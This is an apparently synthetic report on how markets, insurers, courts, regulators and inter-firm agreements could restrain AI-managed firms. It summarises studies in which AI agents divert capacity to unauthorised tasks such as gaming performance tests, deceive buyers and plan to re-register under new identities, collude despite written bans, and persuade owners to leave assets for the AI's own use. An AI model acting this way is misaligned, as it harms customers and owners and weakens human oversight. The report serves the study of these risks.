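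This is a forecast, and some risks would be difficult to insure. In their model, checking costs more when results take longer to appear, so the risk of a bad corporate strategy is far harder to price than the risk of a wrong invoice. Underwriters may be tempted to have AI check the AI, which is cheap but unreliable if both systems have the same blind spots. If a failure hit every firm renting the same AI model, all the claims would arrive at once. An insurer would have to hold much more money in reserve and pass on the cost to restrained and unrestrained firms alike.

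### What diverted computing power costs

Courts and insurers have little basis to act when an AI manager wastes its own firm's resources. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether prices can restrain such a manager instead. In the model, each firm has an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of AI capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the job the test was meant to measure. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The firm's owner knows this but can't control the split.

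If agents throughout the economy divert more AI capacity from useful work, people have less useful AI to work with. Firms then want fewer workers, so wages fall. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, each remaining unit of useful AI capacity is worth more to the firm. In Pinter's main numerical example, halving useful capacity raises the value of one more unit by about 74%. An agent that cares about profit therefore has a stronger reason to return to useful work.

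Shared risk weakens this discipline. Diversion raises the chance of a common loss, for instance by damaging systems that other firms rely on. The loss destroys business income but doesn't reduce the agent's score on the unauthorised task. As the loss becomes more likely, useful work becomes less rewarding relative to that task, so agents divert even more.

The two forces can produce more than one outcome from the same starting conditions. In the example, agents may divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle outcome is unstable, since a small change in what agents expect others to do shifts them towards one of the other two. Even the best outcome, 3% diversion, is alarming with these numbers, because it has a 14% chance of losing 99% of output. At 87% diversion, the chance of that loss is about 99%.

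Pinter chose those values to illustrate the mechanism. To get more realistic ones, he asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central answers gave a single outcome with fairly low diversion "for now". This is very weak evidence about real firms, and Pinter presents it as exploratory. The mechanism is more useful because it suggests that the feedback from shared risk would disappear if a common loss reduced the agent's score as much as it reduced the firm's income.

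All the firms in the model are identical, so it can't show whether firms with more wasteful agents would shrink. Its profit formula suggests they would shrink very slowly. If one firm's agent diverted 3% of its capacity while its rivals' agents diverted nothing, that firm would earn about 1% less, and its growth in the invented market would fall from 14% to about 13.9%. Prices also don't restrain an agent that pursues only its score. Extra checks help less than an owner might expect, because when every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable again.

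### Ratings and deposits in simulated markets

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested reputation directly by letting AI agents trade in a simulated online market. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, for both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertisement, the price and the seller's past ratings. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a good product and $6 by passing off a poor one as good.

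With ratings alone, 13% of sales were deceptive, an average of 46 out of 357 per run. In another version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, and a buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the seller and take the deposit. Deceptive sales then fell to 3%, or 14 out of 462. Sellers' total profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled, so enforcement didn't burden trade.

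The deposit works even if many buyers never complain. A deceptive sale earns $6 minus $8 times the chance of a challenge, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the lies. But the protection weakened when the researchers told sellers that a price war had begun. There were then about as many deceptive sales with deposits (8 per run) as without them (10 per run). The comparison is rough, with only five runs of each version, but it suggests that the check may not hold when competition is fiercest.

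A good reputation doesn't necessarily win the most business either. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, had eight language models and two simple programs bid for work on a simulated freelance platform. The platform gave an agent's reputation more weight than its price. GPT-OSS-120B still won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged only 55% of what clients had offered to pay. Its reputation was 3.34 out of 5. One of the simple programs had almost the same reputation, 3.33, but only 5% of the market, while GPT-5 came second overall with a reputation of 2.80.

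Reputation on this platform measured the quality of past work, not honesty, so it couldn't penalise misconduct that didn't affect the work. Chiu and colleagues also found that when agents can take on many jobs at once, those with the best reputations win a disproportionate share. If ratings measured honesty well, they could shift business to restrained managers much faster than they do among human freelancers, who can take on less work at a time.

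### Buyers and restrained AI developers

In 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that a developer may hold back a product, but not that buyers reward it for doing so, because customers never had the chance to choose between the shelved model and a safer one. It also involves a company that develops AI, not a firm that AI runs.

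In the other case, a buyer punished a company for restraint. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September, after a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

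One government department with military aims is a poor guide to how ordinary customers behave. But as with the lenient garages, a buyer may prefer a seller that doesn't follow a rule protecting someone else.

### Starting again under a new name

Reputation is also a weak check if a firm can abandon its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can either keep its good name or cheat everyone at once and start again. Suppose an AI-run payment service handles $100,000 of customers' money a month and keeps a 5% fee. If its owner values next month's income 2% less than this month's, the honest business is worth $250,000, which is more than the service would gain by stealing the $100,000 and closing for good.

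If the owner can reopen the next day under another name at no cost, and steal whatever new customers send each month, theft becomes the better plan once each new name attracts just over $3,000 a month. The owner's choice therefore depends on how quickly a new name brings in business, not only on what it costs to register one.

Gatta and colleagues also show that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because it brings more money to steal as well as more future income to lose. If the service charged a 1% fee, its honest income would be worth only $50,000, and doubling its business would double how much more it could gain by stealing than by staying honest. A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats would help, but tying up that money makes honest business more expensive.

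AI sellers may adopt this strategy without prompting. When Lei and colleagues questioned their simulated sellers before they acted, 63% intended to return under a new identity, and all of them planned to exploit the end of the game. These were plans, not completed frauds. Real ratings may also be easy to fake. *AgentValve* (2026) describes public registries on the Ethereum blockchain where AI agents have been able to rate one another since January 2026. In measurements it cites, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold of 90.

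A shop with a three-year lease can't easily disappear and reopen under a new name. This danger is much greater among online firms, which are also the most likely to grow quickly.

### Firms with too little to lose

Courts cannot collect more from a firm than it owns. Suppose a small AI-run firm with $100,000 of capital earns an extra $4,000 a year through a practice that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so a firm that had to pay for all of it would stop. But this firm can lose only its $100,000 before going bankrupt, so its expected loss is $1,000 a year and the practice is still profitable. In the invented market, a large group of such firms would grow at about 12.9% a year even after the bankruptcies, well above the rate of the restrained firms.

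Owners can make the problem worse by taking profits out before anyone sues. Compulsory insurance would help if premiums reflected each firm's conduct. A chain with $10 million of capital could pay the full $1 million, but its owner could avoid paying it all by splitting the chain into 100 companies with $100,000 each. An AI manager makes this easy because the owner can run a copy in each company. Unless courts hold the owner responsible for all the companies, each copy puts only its own company's money at risk.

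## Examining regulation of AI-run firms

Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm, by which time the firm responsible may have little money left. Legislators can also set conditions a firm must meet before it trades.

### How law changes which firms grow

A regulator can close unrestrained firms or force them to restrain their managers. If it removes a share x of the unrestrained capital in the invented market each year, restrained and unrestrained firms grow equally fast when 1.14(1 − x) = 1.10, so x is about 3.5%. The regulator therefore doesn't have to find every offender, as long as it removes at least that share each year.

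A law can also remove the savings a firm gets from dropping a restraint. If every firm must pay for the same human reviews, no firm gains by skipping them, and all the firms in the market grow at 10%. This works even if oversight isn't profitable, but inspectors have to notice when a firm only pretends to review decisions.

A third option is to hold a person liable. Suppose an unrestrained manager earns a firm with $100,000 of capital an extra $4,000 a year, but exposes its owner to a 10% yearly chance of a $50,000 personal fine. The fine costs the owner $5,000 a year on average, which is more than the extra earnings, so the owner does better with a restrained manager. The owner would still owe the fine if the firm went bankrupt.

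### Human directors and AI personhood

Company law already requires some human involvement. The Delaware Code requires a corporation's board to have at least one member, and every member must be a "natural person", meaning a human. California and Nevada have similar rules, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. In the United Kingdom, a company needs only one human director, and the others may be companies. A 2015 Act would ban nearly all corporate directors, but the government has not brought the ban into force, according to the law firm Burness Paull.

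Rules that require directors to be human still allow an AI system to run the firm. Delaware corporations must be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, so human directors can leave prices, purchases and hiring to an AI manager. One person can also be a director of many companies. The requirement is therefore a small burden on an unrestrained firm, though it gives courts and regulators somebody to question.

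Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and go to court in its own name. Idaho's has been in effect since 1 July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024, and at least nine legislatures have passed or considered such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's legislature approved a bill in April 2026 by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House. The bill excludes AI from the legal definition of a "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

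Denying personhood prevents an AI manager from owning the firm, but a human owner can still leave every decision to it. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from leadership positions in businesses as well as from owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A Kentucky state representative has proposed that nobody could use AI as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The Kentucky bill is closer to making a human answerable because it concerns who faces prosecution rather than who holds which title.

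Even Ohio's ban could be easy to avoid. An owner could hire someone as "manager" to approve whatever the AI recommended, and a court would then have to decide how much thought that person must put into each approval.

### Duties for developers and for firms that use AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). New York's governor has signed amendments to a similar law, the RAISE Act (LexBlog). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York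 RAISE Act*, 2026).

A shop that rents a model from such a developer has no duties under either law. Neither law stops the shop's owner from telling the AI manager to mislead suppliers or to stop asking for approval, though other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply. The two laws may help indirectly if they lead a developer to train safer models, because every firm that rents those models then gets a safer manager, although the owner still controls the manager's instructions and tools.

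The European Union's AI Act applies to firms that use AI. Developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. A firm that uses one must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, dismissing workers and judging whether someone can repay a loan. If Mona screened applicants for its café in Stockholm, these rules would cover that work but not its stock orders. The Act therefore requires human oversight of certain decisions but lets an AI manager run the rest of the firm without it.

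The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that, shortly before then, EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends the Act. The European Commission had proposed postponing the duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. On that timetable, a European firm's duty to oversee an AI system that hires people would begin more than three years after the Act's adoption in 2024.

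### Companies that software controls

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that software could control a company without any change in the law. Bayern's method uses a limited liability company (LLC), which doesn't need a board. A founder creates the LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits it to act as a program decides. The founder, who is the only member, then transfers the program to the LLC and withdraws. The company still exists, but no person has the right to direct it. Some states dissolve a company that has no members, which a founder might try to avoid by having two companies own each other.

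Most owners have no reason to set up a firm without an owner, because they want the profits. But such a firm would be less restrained, because it would have no owner who could stop its manager or be held financially liable. It could also reinvest the profits it would otherwise pay out, so a few of these firms could gain market share even if hardly any founders wanted to create one.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took up the idea in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and was more worried by it. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, quotes LoPucki's conclusion that it is "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. American states write their own company law and recognise companies formed in other states, so if one state banned AI control, a firm could register in another. States also have a financial reason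 to accept such firms. According to Davis, Delaware gets about a quarter of its annual budget from incorporation-related fees.

LoPucki's conclusion is too strong for many of the rules that matter here. The state of incorporation decides who may manage a company, but laws on fraud, employment and product safety apply where the firm does business. Andon Market has to follow California's employment law wherever its owner is registered. Competition for incorporations therefore threatens rules about human oversight more than rules about how firms treat customers. California could still require any firm that hires people there to name a human who is responsible for its AI manager.

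Delaware is an example of this competition. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a new type of business, the artificial intelligence company, which an AI agent would manage. John Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argue in Fortune (2026) that giving an autonomous system a legal identity gives people a specific entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. A state senator who supports the plan said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News.

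Each company would have one member, a person or an organisation, responsible for giving it enough capital. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, that member would lose limited liability by underfunding the company or using it for fraud. The companies could operate only in a supervised trial, overseen by a committee including the state attorney general. But the bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware that the bill also aims to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. An owner who had put in enough capital and committed no fraud would then have less reason to restrain the AI manager.

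Under the bill, many of the records that these companies give regulators would also be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The bill was still a draft on 19 November (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). It needs approval from three-fifths of the members of each house (Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, 2026). In October the chairman of a US House committee asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

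### A-corps and the selection of accountable firms

Arbel and colleagues propose a similar type of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which they want eventually to be compulsory for AI agents that do business with the public. Humans would own each A-corp, and AI systems would run it. A public registry would record its owners and the digital keys that prove an action was taken by the A-corp. The AI manager would hold the main key and could give other AI agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check these permissions in milliseconds.

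The registry would address the problems of tracing an AI agent's actions to a human and of deciding which AI to penalise when thousands of copies and helper agents work together. Arbel and colleagues avoid the second problem by treating the whole A-corp as one agent, because it has assets a court can take.

Proponents of regulating AI-run firms, or A-corps, expect selection among the firms to make regulation work. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, so it has good reason to share control only with AI systems that have the same goals. Some managers will misjudge this and give broad powers to an AI with other aims. The two will then race to spend the firm's assets, and the firm will fail. The surviving A-corps will mostly be those that act like a single agent with stable goals. Since a fine would leave them less to pursue those goals with, they will obey the law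 even if none of their AI systems cares about it.

Selection would probably remove the worst-run A-corps quickly, but smaller problems could last much longer. If badly organised A-corps lost 4% of their capital each year to helper agents' private projects and otherwise grew at 14%, their net growth would be about 9.4% a year. Well-organised A-corps that grew at the full 14% and started with 10% of the market would then need about 54 years to reach half of it.

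A well-organised firm also isn't necessarily lawful. If breaking the law pays more than the expected penalty, an A-corp with stable goals will break it, and may hide this better than a badly organised one. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, selection made careful work more common only where errors cost money. Expecting A-corps to be lawful therefore depends on enforcement, which selection can't replace.

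An A-corp may also own too little for a penalty to deter it. The earlier example involved a practice that earns $4,000 a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 million of harm. An A-corp would need more than $400,000 of capital for its expected loss to exceed that gain. Arbel and colleagues think the costs of registering and funding each A-corp will discourage managers from creating large numbers of them, but a capital requirement below $400,000 wouldn't be enough to deter this practice.

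Selection might also weaken AI managers' deference to owners. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its AI managers, which may differ from its owner's. An owner can take out the assets and close the firm. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let the AI use some of the firm's assets for its own purposes, as a kind of salary. A manager that persuaded its owner to leave more money in the business would control a faster-growing firm.

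The case for the registry is stronger than the argument about selection. The registry would let investigators connect a fraudulent firm to its owner's earlier ones, which would make it harder to cheat and reopen under a new name. Arbel and colleagues explain why the market wouldn't achieve this alone. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with its operator, and some buyers prefer not to know who is selling to them. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose requiring businesses to check the credentials of AI agents, as banks check their customers' identities.

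### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey a rule when disobeying it is profitable. In each run, two agents managed rival firms that made the same two goods. Every round, each agent chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. This is a Cournot market, a standard model of competition. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude by each specialising in a different good, so that each firm faced little competition.

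One group of agents had no rule against collusion, and a second had a ban written into its prompts. In the third, a program checked for signs of collusion each round and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could return to good standing by competing again. Each group had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs.

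| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference to severe collusion. If the ban had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 45% of the time. With the ban, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. Enforced rules lowered the score for all three models and all three mixed pairs.

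This is good evidence that an instruction in a prompt may not prevent collusion when collusion is profitable, but the comparison favoured the enforced rules in several ways. The program penalised specialisation and market concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion, so some agents may have learned to avoid the measured pattern while still keeping output low. Profits fell by about 16%, but this overstates any gain to customers because the fines also reduced profits. The agents under enforcement also got a notice each round with their current status and advice on recovering from a penalty. A fourth group with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines themselves mattered.

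Enforcement was also far more intensive than any real regulator could manage. The program saw every firm's output and issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected size of that penalty. In the invented market, the unrestrained firms' extra profit is 4 of every 14 units, or about 29%. A fine of a whole year's profit cancels this advantage only if a regulator imposes it on each firm in about 29% of years. A fine of 35% of profit, the lowest rate in the experiment, would have to come in 82% of years.

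### Slow regulators, influential firms and foreign rivals

Regulators often take years to act, but the delay matters less if market selection is the only force changing the industry. In the hypothetical market, selection alone raises the unrestrained share only from 10% to 13.7% over ten years. If all firms instead grow at the same rate, but the owners of 10% of the remaining restrained capital free their managers each year, the share reaches about 69%. A regulator would then have to impose restraint on most of the industry, against the wishes of most of its owners.

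Those owners may also influence the rules. In Delaware, the head of an AI company promoted the plan for AI-managed companies, and a corporate lawyer was the bill's main drafter. People who might be harmed by such companies had less obvious influence. This doesn't show that the bill is bad, since somebody with expertise had to write it. Rules can also favour large firms by accident. If compliance costs every firm $20,000 a year, that is 20% of capital for a firm with $100,000 and 0.2% for one with $10 million. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on large developers, which avoids this problem but leaves out most firms that AI might run.

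Few of these rules limit lawful expansion. Arbel and colleagues mention a licence that could, by letting an A-corp grow only as it builds a record of trustworthy conduct. This would slow new restrained firms as well as unrestrained ones, so its effect on each group's share would depend on how well regulators could tell the two apart.

Strict national rules could also shift business abroad. If a country restrains its own firms but lets customers buy from unrestrained foreign ones, the foreign firms keep their growth advantage. The country can prevent this by applying its rules to every firm that sells there, wherever the firm is incorporated. The EU's AI Act, for example, also covers firms outside the EU when people use their AI's output inside it. Such rules are easiest to enforce against a business with premises in the country, such as a café, which inspectors can visit. An online firm with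 no local staff or assets can ignore a fine unless banks, payment companies or foreign courts help to collect it.

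## Examining agreements among firms and refusal to trade with violators

Other firms can sometimes punish an unrestrained firm that no regulator can reach. An online shop that ignores a foreign fine still needs suppliers, advertisers and a payment company, and restrained firms could agree not to deal with it. But each firm in the agreement would also have to stay restrained itself, even when it could earn more by not doing so.

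### Wanting a rule and breaking it

In the invented market, restrained firms grow at 10% whatever their rivals do. Suppose instead that firms can harm each other. If one advertises falsely, it takes customers from the other, and if both do, customers stop trusting either. The table shows a year's profit for two firms that each have 100 units of capital, with firm A's profit first.

| | B keeps the restraint | B drops it |
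|---|---|---|
| A keeps the restraint | 10, 10 | 6, 14 |
| A drops it | 14, 6 | 8, 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by dropping the restraint, and the same is true for B. If both drop it, each earns 8 instead of the 10 each would earn if both kept it. In this prisoner's dilemma, an owner can sincerely support a rule that binds every firm and still loosen the constraints on the firm's own AI manager while no such rule exists.

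Firms want such a rule only if they would harm each other without it. If both could earn 14 by misleading customers, the customers would want a rule against it, but the firms wouldn't.

An agreement can hold without a court if the firms compete for many years and each drops the restraint after it catches the other cheating. A cheat then earns 4 extra units a year until its rival notices, and 2 units less than before in every year after that. Keeping the agreement pays if

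δ^d ≥ 2/3

where d is the number of years it takes the rival to notice and δ is the value an owner puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. With δ at 0.9, cheating doesn't pay if the rival notices within three years, but it does if the rival takes four.

Agreements are harder to keep among many firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. The workers are also customers, so every layoff reduces demand. A firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but in a market of N firms it bears only 1/N of the lost demand. With the paper's illustrative numbers, two firms automate one and a half times as much as would maximise their joint profit, and firms in a very crowded market automate twice as much.

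Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would be self-enforcing and that only a tax on automation would solve the problem. But the firms in their model choose only once, so none can later punish another for breaking an agreement. The conclusion is therefore too strong for firms that deal with one another for years.

Firms that never join an agreement can also undermine it. A few outsiders might need more than a century to take over the market through faster growth alone, but members might abandon the agreement much sooner, once they see outsiders taking their customers.

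### Farmers that must trade

If every firm in an agreement drops its restraint to punish one cheat, the honest firms suffer too. Refusing to trade with the cheat is a more precise punishment, and Chassang tests it in *Interactive Alignment*. Half of the AI agents in the simulation grow barley and half grow hops, and they need both crops to make beer. Each round pairs every barley farmer with a random hops farmer, and they make beer only if both agree to trade. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give people to drink and how much to use for expansion.

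In the mathematical version of the model, an agent sends people the share s that maximises

log(1 − s) + α × log s

where α is the weight it gives to people. The solution is s = α/(1 + α), so an agent with an α of 0 sends nothing and one with an α of 1 sends half.

Some farms close each round, and the others compete to take them over. Among farms that grow the same crop, the chance that farm i wins a vacant one is

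(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ / Σ(1 − sⱼ)bⱼ

where b is the amount of beer a farm has made and the sum covers all the competing farms. The new farm inherits the winner's principles. If everyone trades, a selfish farm that keeps all its beer is therefore twice as likely to win as one that sends half to people. With 40% of farms changing hands each round, as in the simulation, selfish farms that started as 1% of the population would reach half of it in about 15 rounds.

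The simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making all the decisions. Each agent had a constitution, a list of up to ten written principles that was also its only memory between rounds. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of each:

- Simple altruists return at least half of their beer to people and trade with anyone.
- First-order enforcers also reject partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
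- Recursive enforcers also reject partners that aren't selective in the same way about their own partners.
- Pragmatic enforcers apply all these trading rules only if farms returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the previous round. Otherwise they accept any partner that returns something. They return half of their own beer if their partner commits to sharing, and 30% if it doesn't.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Total beer made | Successful trades |
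|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| First-order enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Sharing collapsed quickly among the simple altruists. Both kinds of strict enforcer kept sharing for longer, but by the last 20 rounds the share had fallen to about 6% for all three groups. The pragmatic enforcers' share also fell, but it stayed above the others' throughout.

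Refusing to trade reduces output. Recursive enforcers made 23% less beer than simple altruists and sent people barely more than first-order enforcers did. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as recursive ones but sent people a quarter more beer. The four groups ranked in the same order when Chassang repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, so the result isn't specific to one model.

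### Why strict enforcement fails

First-order enforcement fails because nobody punishes a farm that stops enforcing. Such a farm still shares its beer, so the enforcers accept it, and it can also trade with selfish farms. As these farms spread, selfish farms find plenty of trading partners. Adding a rule against farms that trade with selfish ones leaves the same problem, because no further rule punishes a farm that stops enforcing the new one.

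The recursive rule closes this gap by applying to itself. Chassang proves that recursive enforcement is evolutionarily stable, so a few farms of another type can't spread. But if selfish farms make up a share u of the population and trade only with each other, they invest u on average, while the enforcers invest (1 − s)(1 − u). The selfish farms grow faster once

u > (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If the enforcers send half their beer to people, this threshold is one third. Above it, the enforcers lose ground quickly because they refuse a growing number of partners and still give half their beer away.

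Random changes will eventually push a small population over the threshold. In a population of ten farms, where changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, recursive enforcers that share half would make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time.

Pragmatic enforcers in the mathematical model avoid this by acting selfishly while they are in the minority, trading with everyone and sending people nothing. They can start to exclude selfish farms once they are at least half of the population. If they intend to share as much as half of their beer, they must wait until they are two thirds of the population before they send people anything. Chassang proves that when changes are rare, such farms control the population at least half of the time. The proof again assumes that changes are equally likely in both directions. Chassang considers this optimistic because an agent can weaken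 a principle in many ways but has few ways to rediscover it.

In the simulation, though, much of the decline could have happened without selection. Each round, a quarter of the farms had one of their ten slots for principles rewritten from scratch. Each principle had a 2.5% chance of being overwritten per round, so only about 8% of copies would survive 100 rounds. Agents might write a lost principle again, and other revisions might weaken it further. Chassang ran no neutral condition like the one in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, so it's unclear how much of the decline came from faster growth by selfish farms. The differences between the four groups are better evidence, because all four faced the same rewriting.

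### Reading another firm's rules

These results depend on each agent seeing its partner's constitution, or an accurate summary of it, before they trade. Suppose enforcers that share half of their beer fail to recognise some selfish farms. A selfish farm invests twice as much from each trade, so the enforcers must recognise selfish farms more than half of the time to avoid being outgrown. If they also wrongly reject a tenth of honest partners, only 81% of honest pairs trade, and the required recognition rate rises to about 60%.

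Smaller violations are harder to stop. The simulation's enforcers return at least 50% but accept partners that commit to only 40%, so a farm can cut the share it returns from 50% to 40% and invest 20% more from each trade without punishment. Raising the minimum to 50% would help, but a farm could still cheat by less than its partners can measure, as with the self-promoting machines of Ely and Szentes.

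A firm could also publish one set of instructions and run its AI manager on another. Chassang accepts that outsiders would struggle to check whether an agent follows its constitution in every decision, especially without seeing trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge each other's observed choices. This would work for conduct that trading partners can see, such as late payments, but a supplier has little way of knowing whether a shop lies to its customers or ignores its owner.

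Random pairing also makes refusal more powerful than it would be in most markets. A rare selfish farm meets almost only enforcers, whereas a real firm can look for partners that don't care how it behaves. In the invented market, refusal would have to cost unrestrained firms more than 4 of every 14 units of profit to reverse their growth advantage, and more still if restrained firms also lost profit by refusing trades. Refusal could plausibly cost that much if a few payment companies or AI suppliers take part, but this is less likely if only other shops do. An acquisitive manager could also get around refusal by buying the suppliers it needs. Chassang notes that agents can't discipline each other once production is concentrated in a few hands.

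### Sanctions in a race

Han, Pereira and their co-authors study agreements between AI developers that compete for one large prize, such as market dominance. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. An unsafe developer works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

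Suppose the prize is far larger than anything the teams earn along the way. If both are safe, each can expect half of the prize. A safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one, which wins the whole prize if it avoids disaster. By comparing average returns per round of work, Han and colleagues find that both teams do better if both are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

but that safe conduct spreads by imitation only when

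p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe teams are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if all were safe, but they become unsafe anyway. Above 78%, they choose safety without a rule. Below 33%, a safety rule makes the teams worse off, though it might still be worthwhile if disasters also hurt outsiders.

Catching unsafe teams does little in a short race, because a team that loses one round's income can still win the prize. Copying the other team's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, doesn't help either. In a long race the regular income matters more, so detection can keep teams acting safely. AI-run shops are closer to the long race, because no shop wins a prize that ends the competition.

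*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe teams that punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, losing some speed themselves. If punishment slows both teams equally and is severe enough to stop them, safety wins across the whole range from 33% to 78%. A firm would then have to halt its own business to stop a rival's. But punishers don't slow each other down, so they lose little speed by keeping up the threat once most teams are punishers.

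Punishment can also suppress useful risk-taking when disasters are unlikely. Rewards that speed up safe teams avoid this problem. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) suggests another solution, in which teams promise each other to act safely and punish those that break the promise. For AI-run firms, this would mean a voluntary code that penalises members who break it but not firms that refuse to join.

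Firms may be most likely to break such an agreement when they are behind their competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led participants to make unsafe choices. A penalty that slows a violator could therefore give it another reason to cheat.

### AI developers try to slow down

The main recent attempts at coordination involve companies that develop AI, not AI-run firms. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being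 Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

The developers are better placed to reach an agreement than firms in most industries because there are few of them and some of their leaders say openly that they want restraint. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In September, the sponsors of state AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called for a jointly negotiated agreement that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

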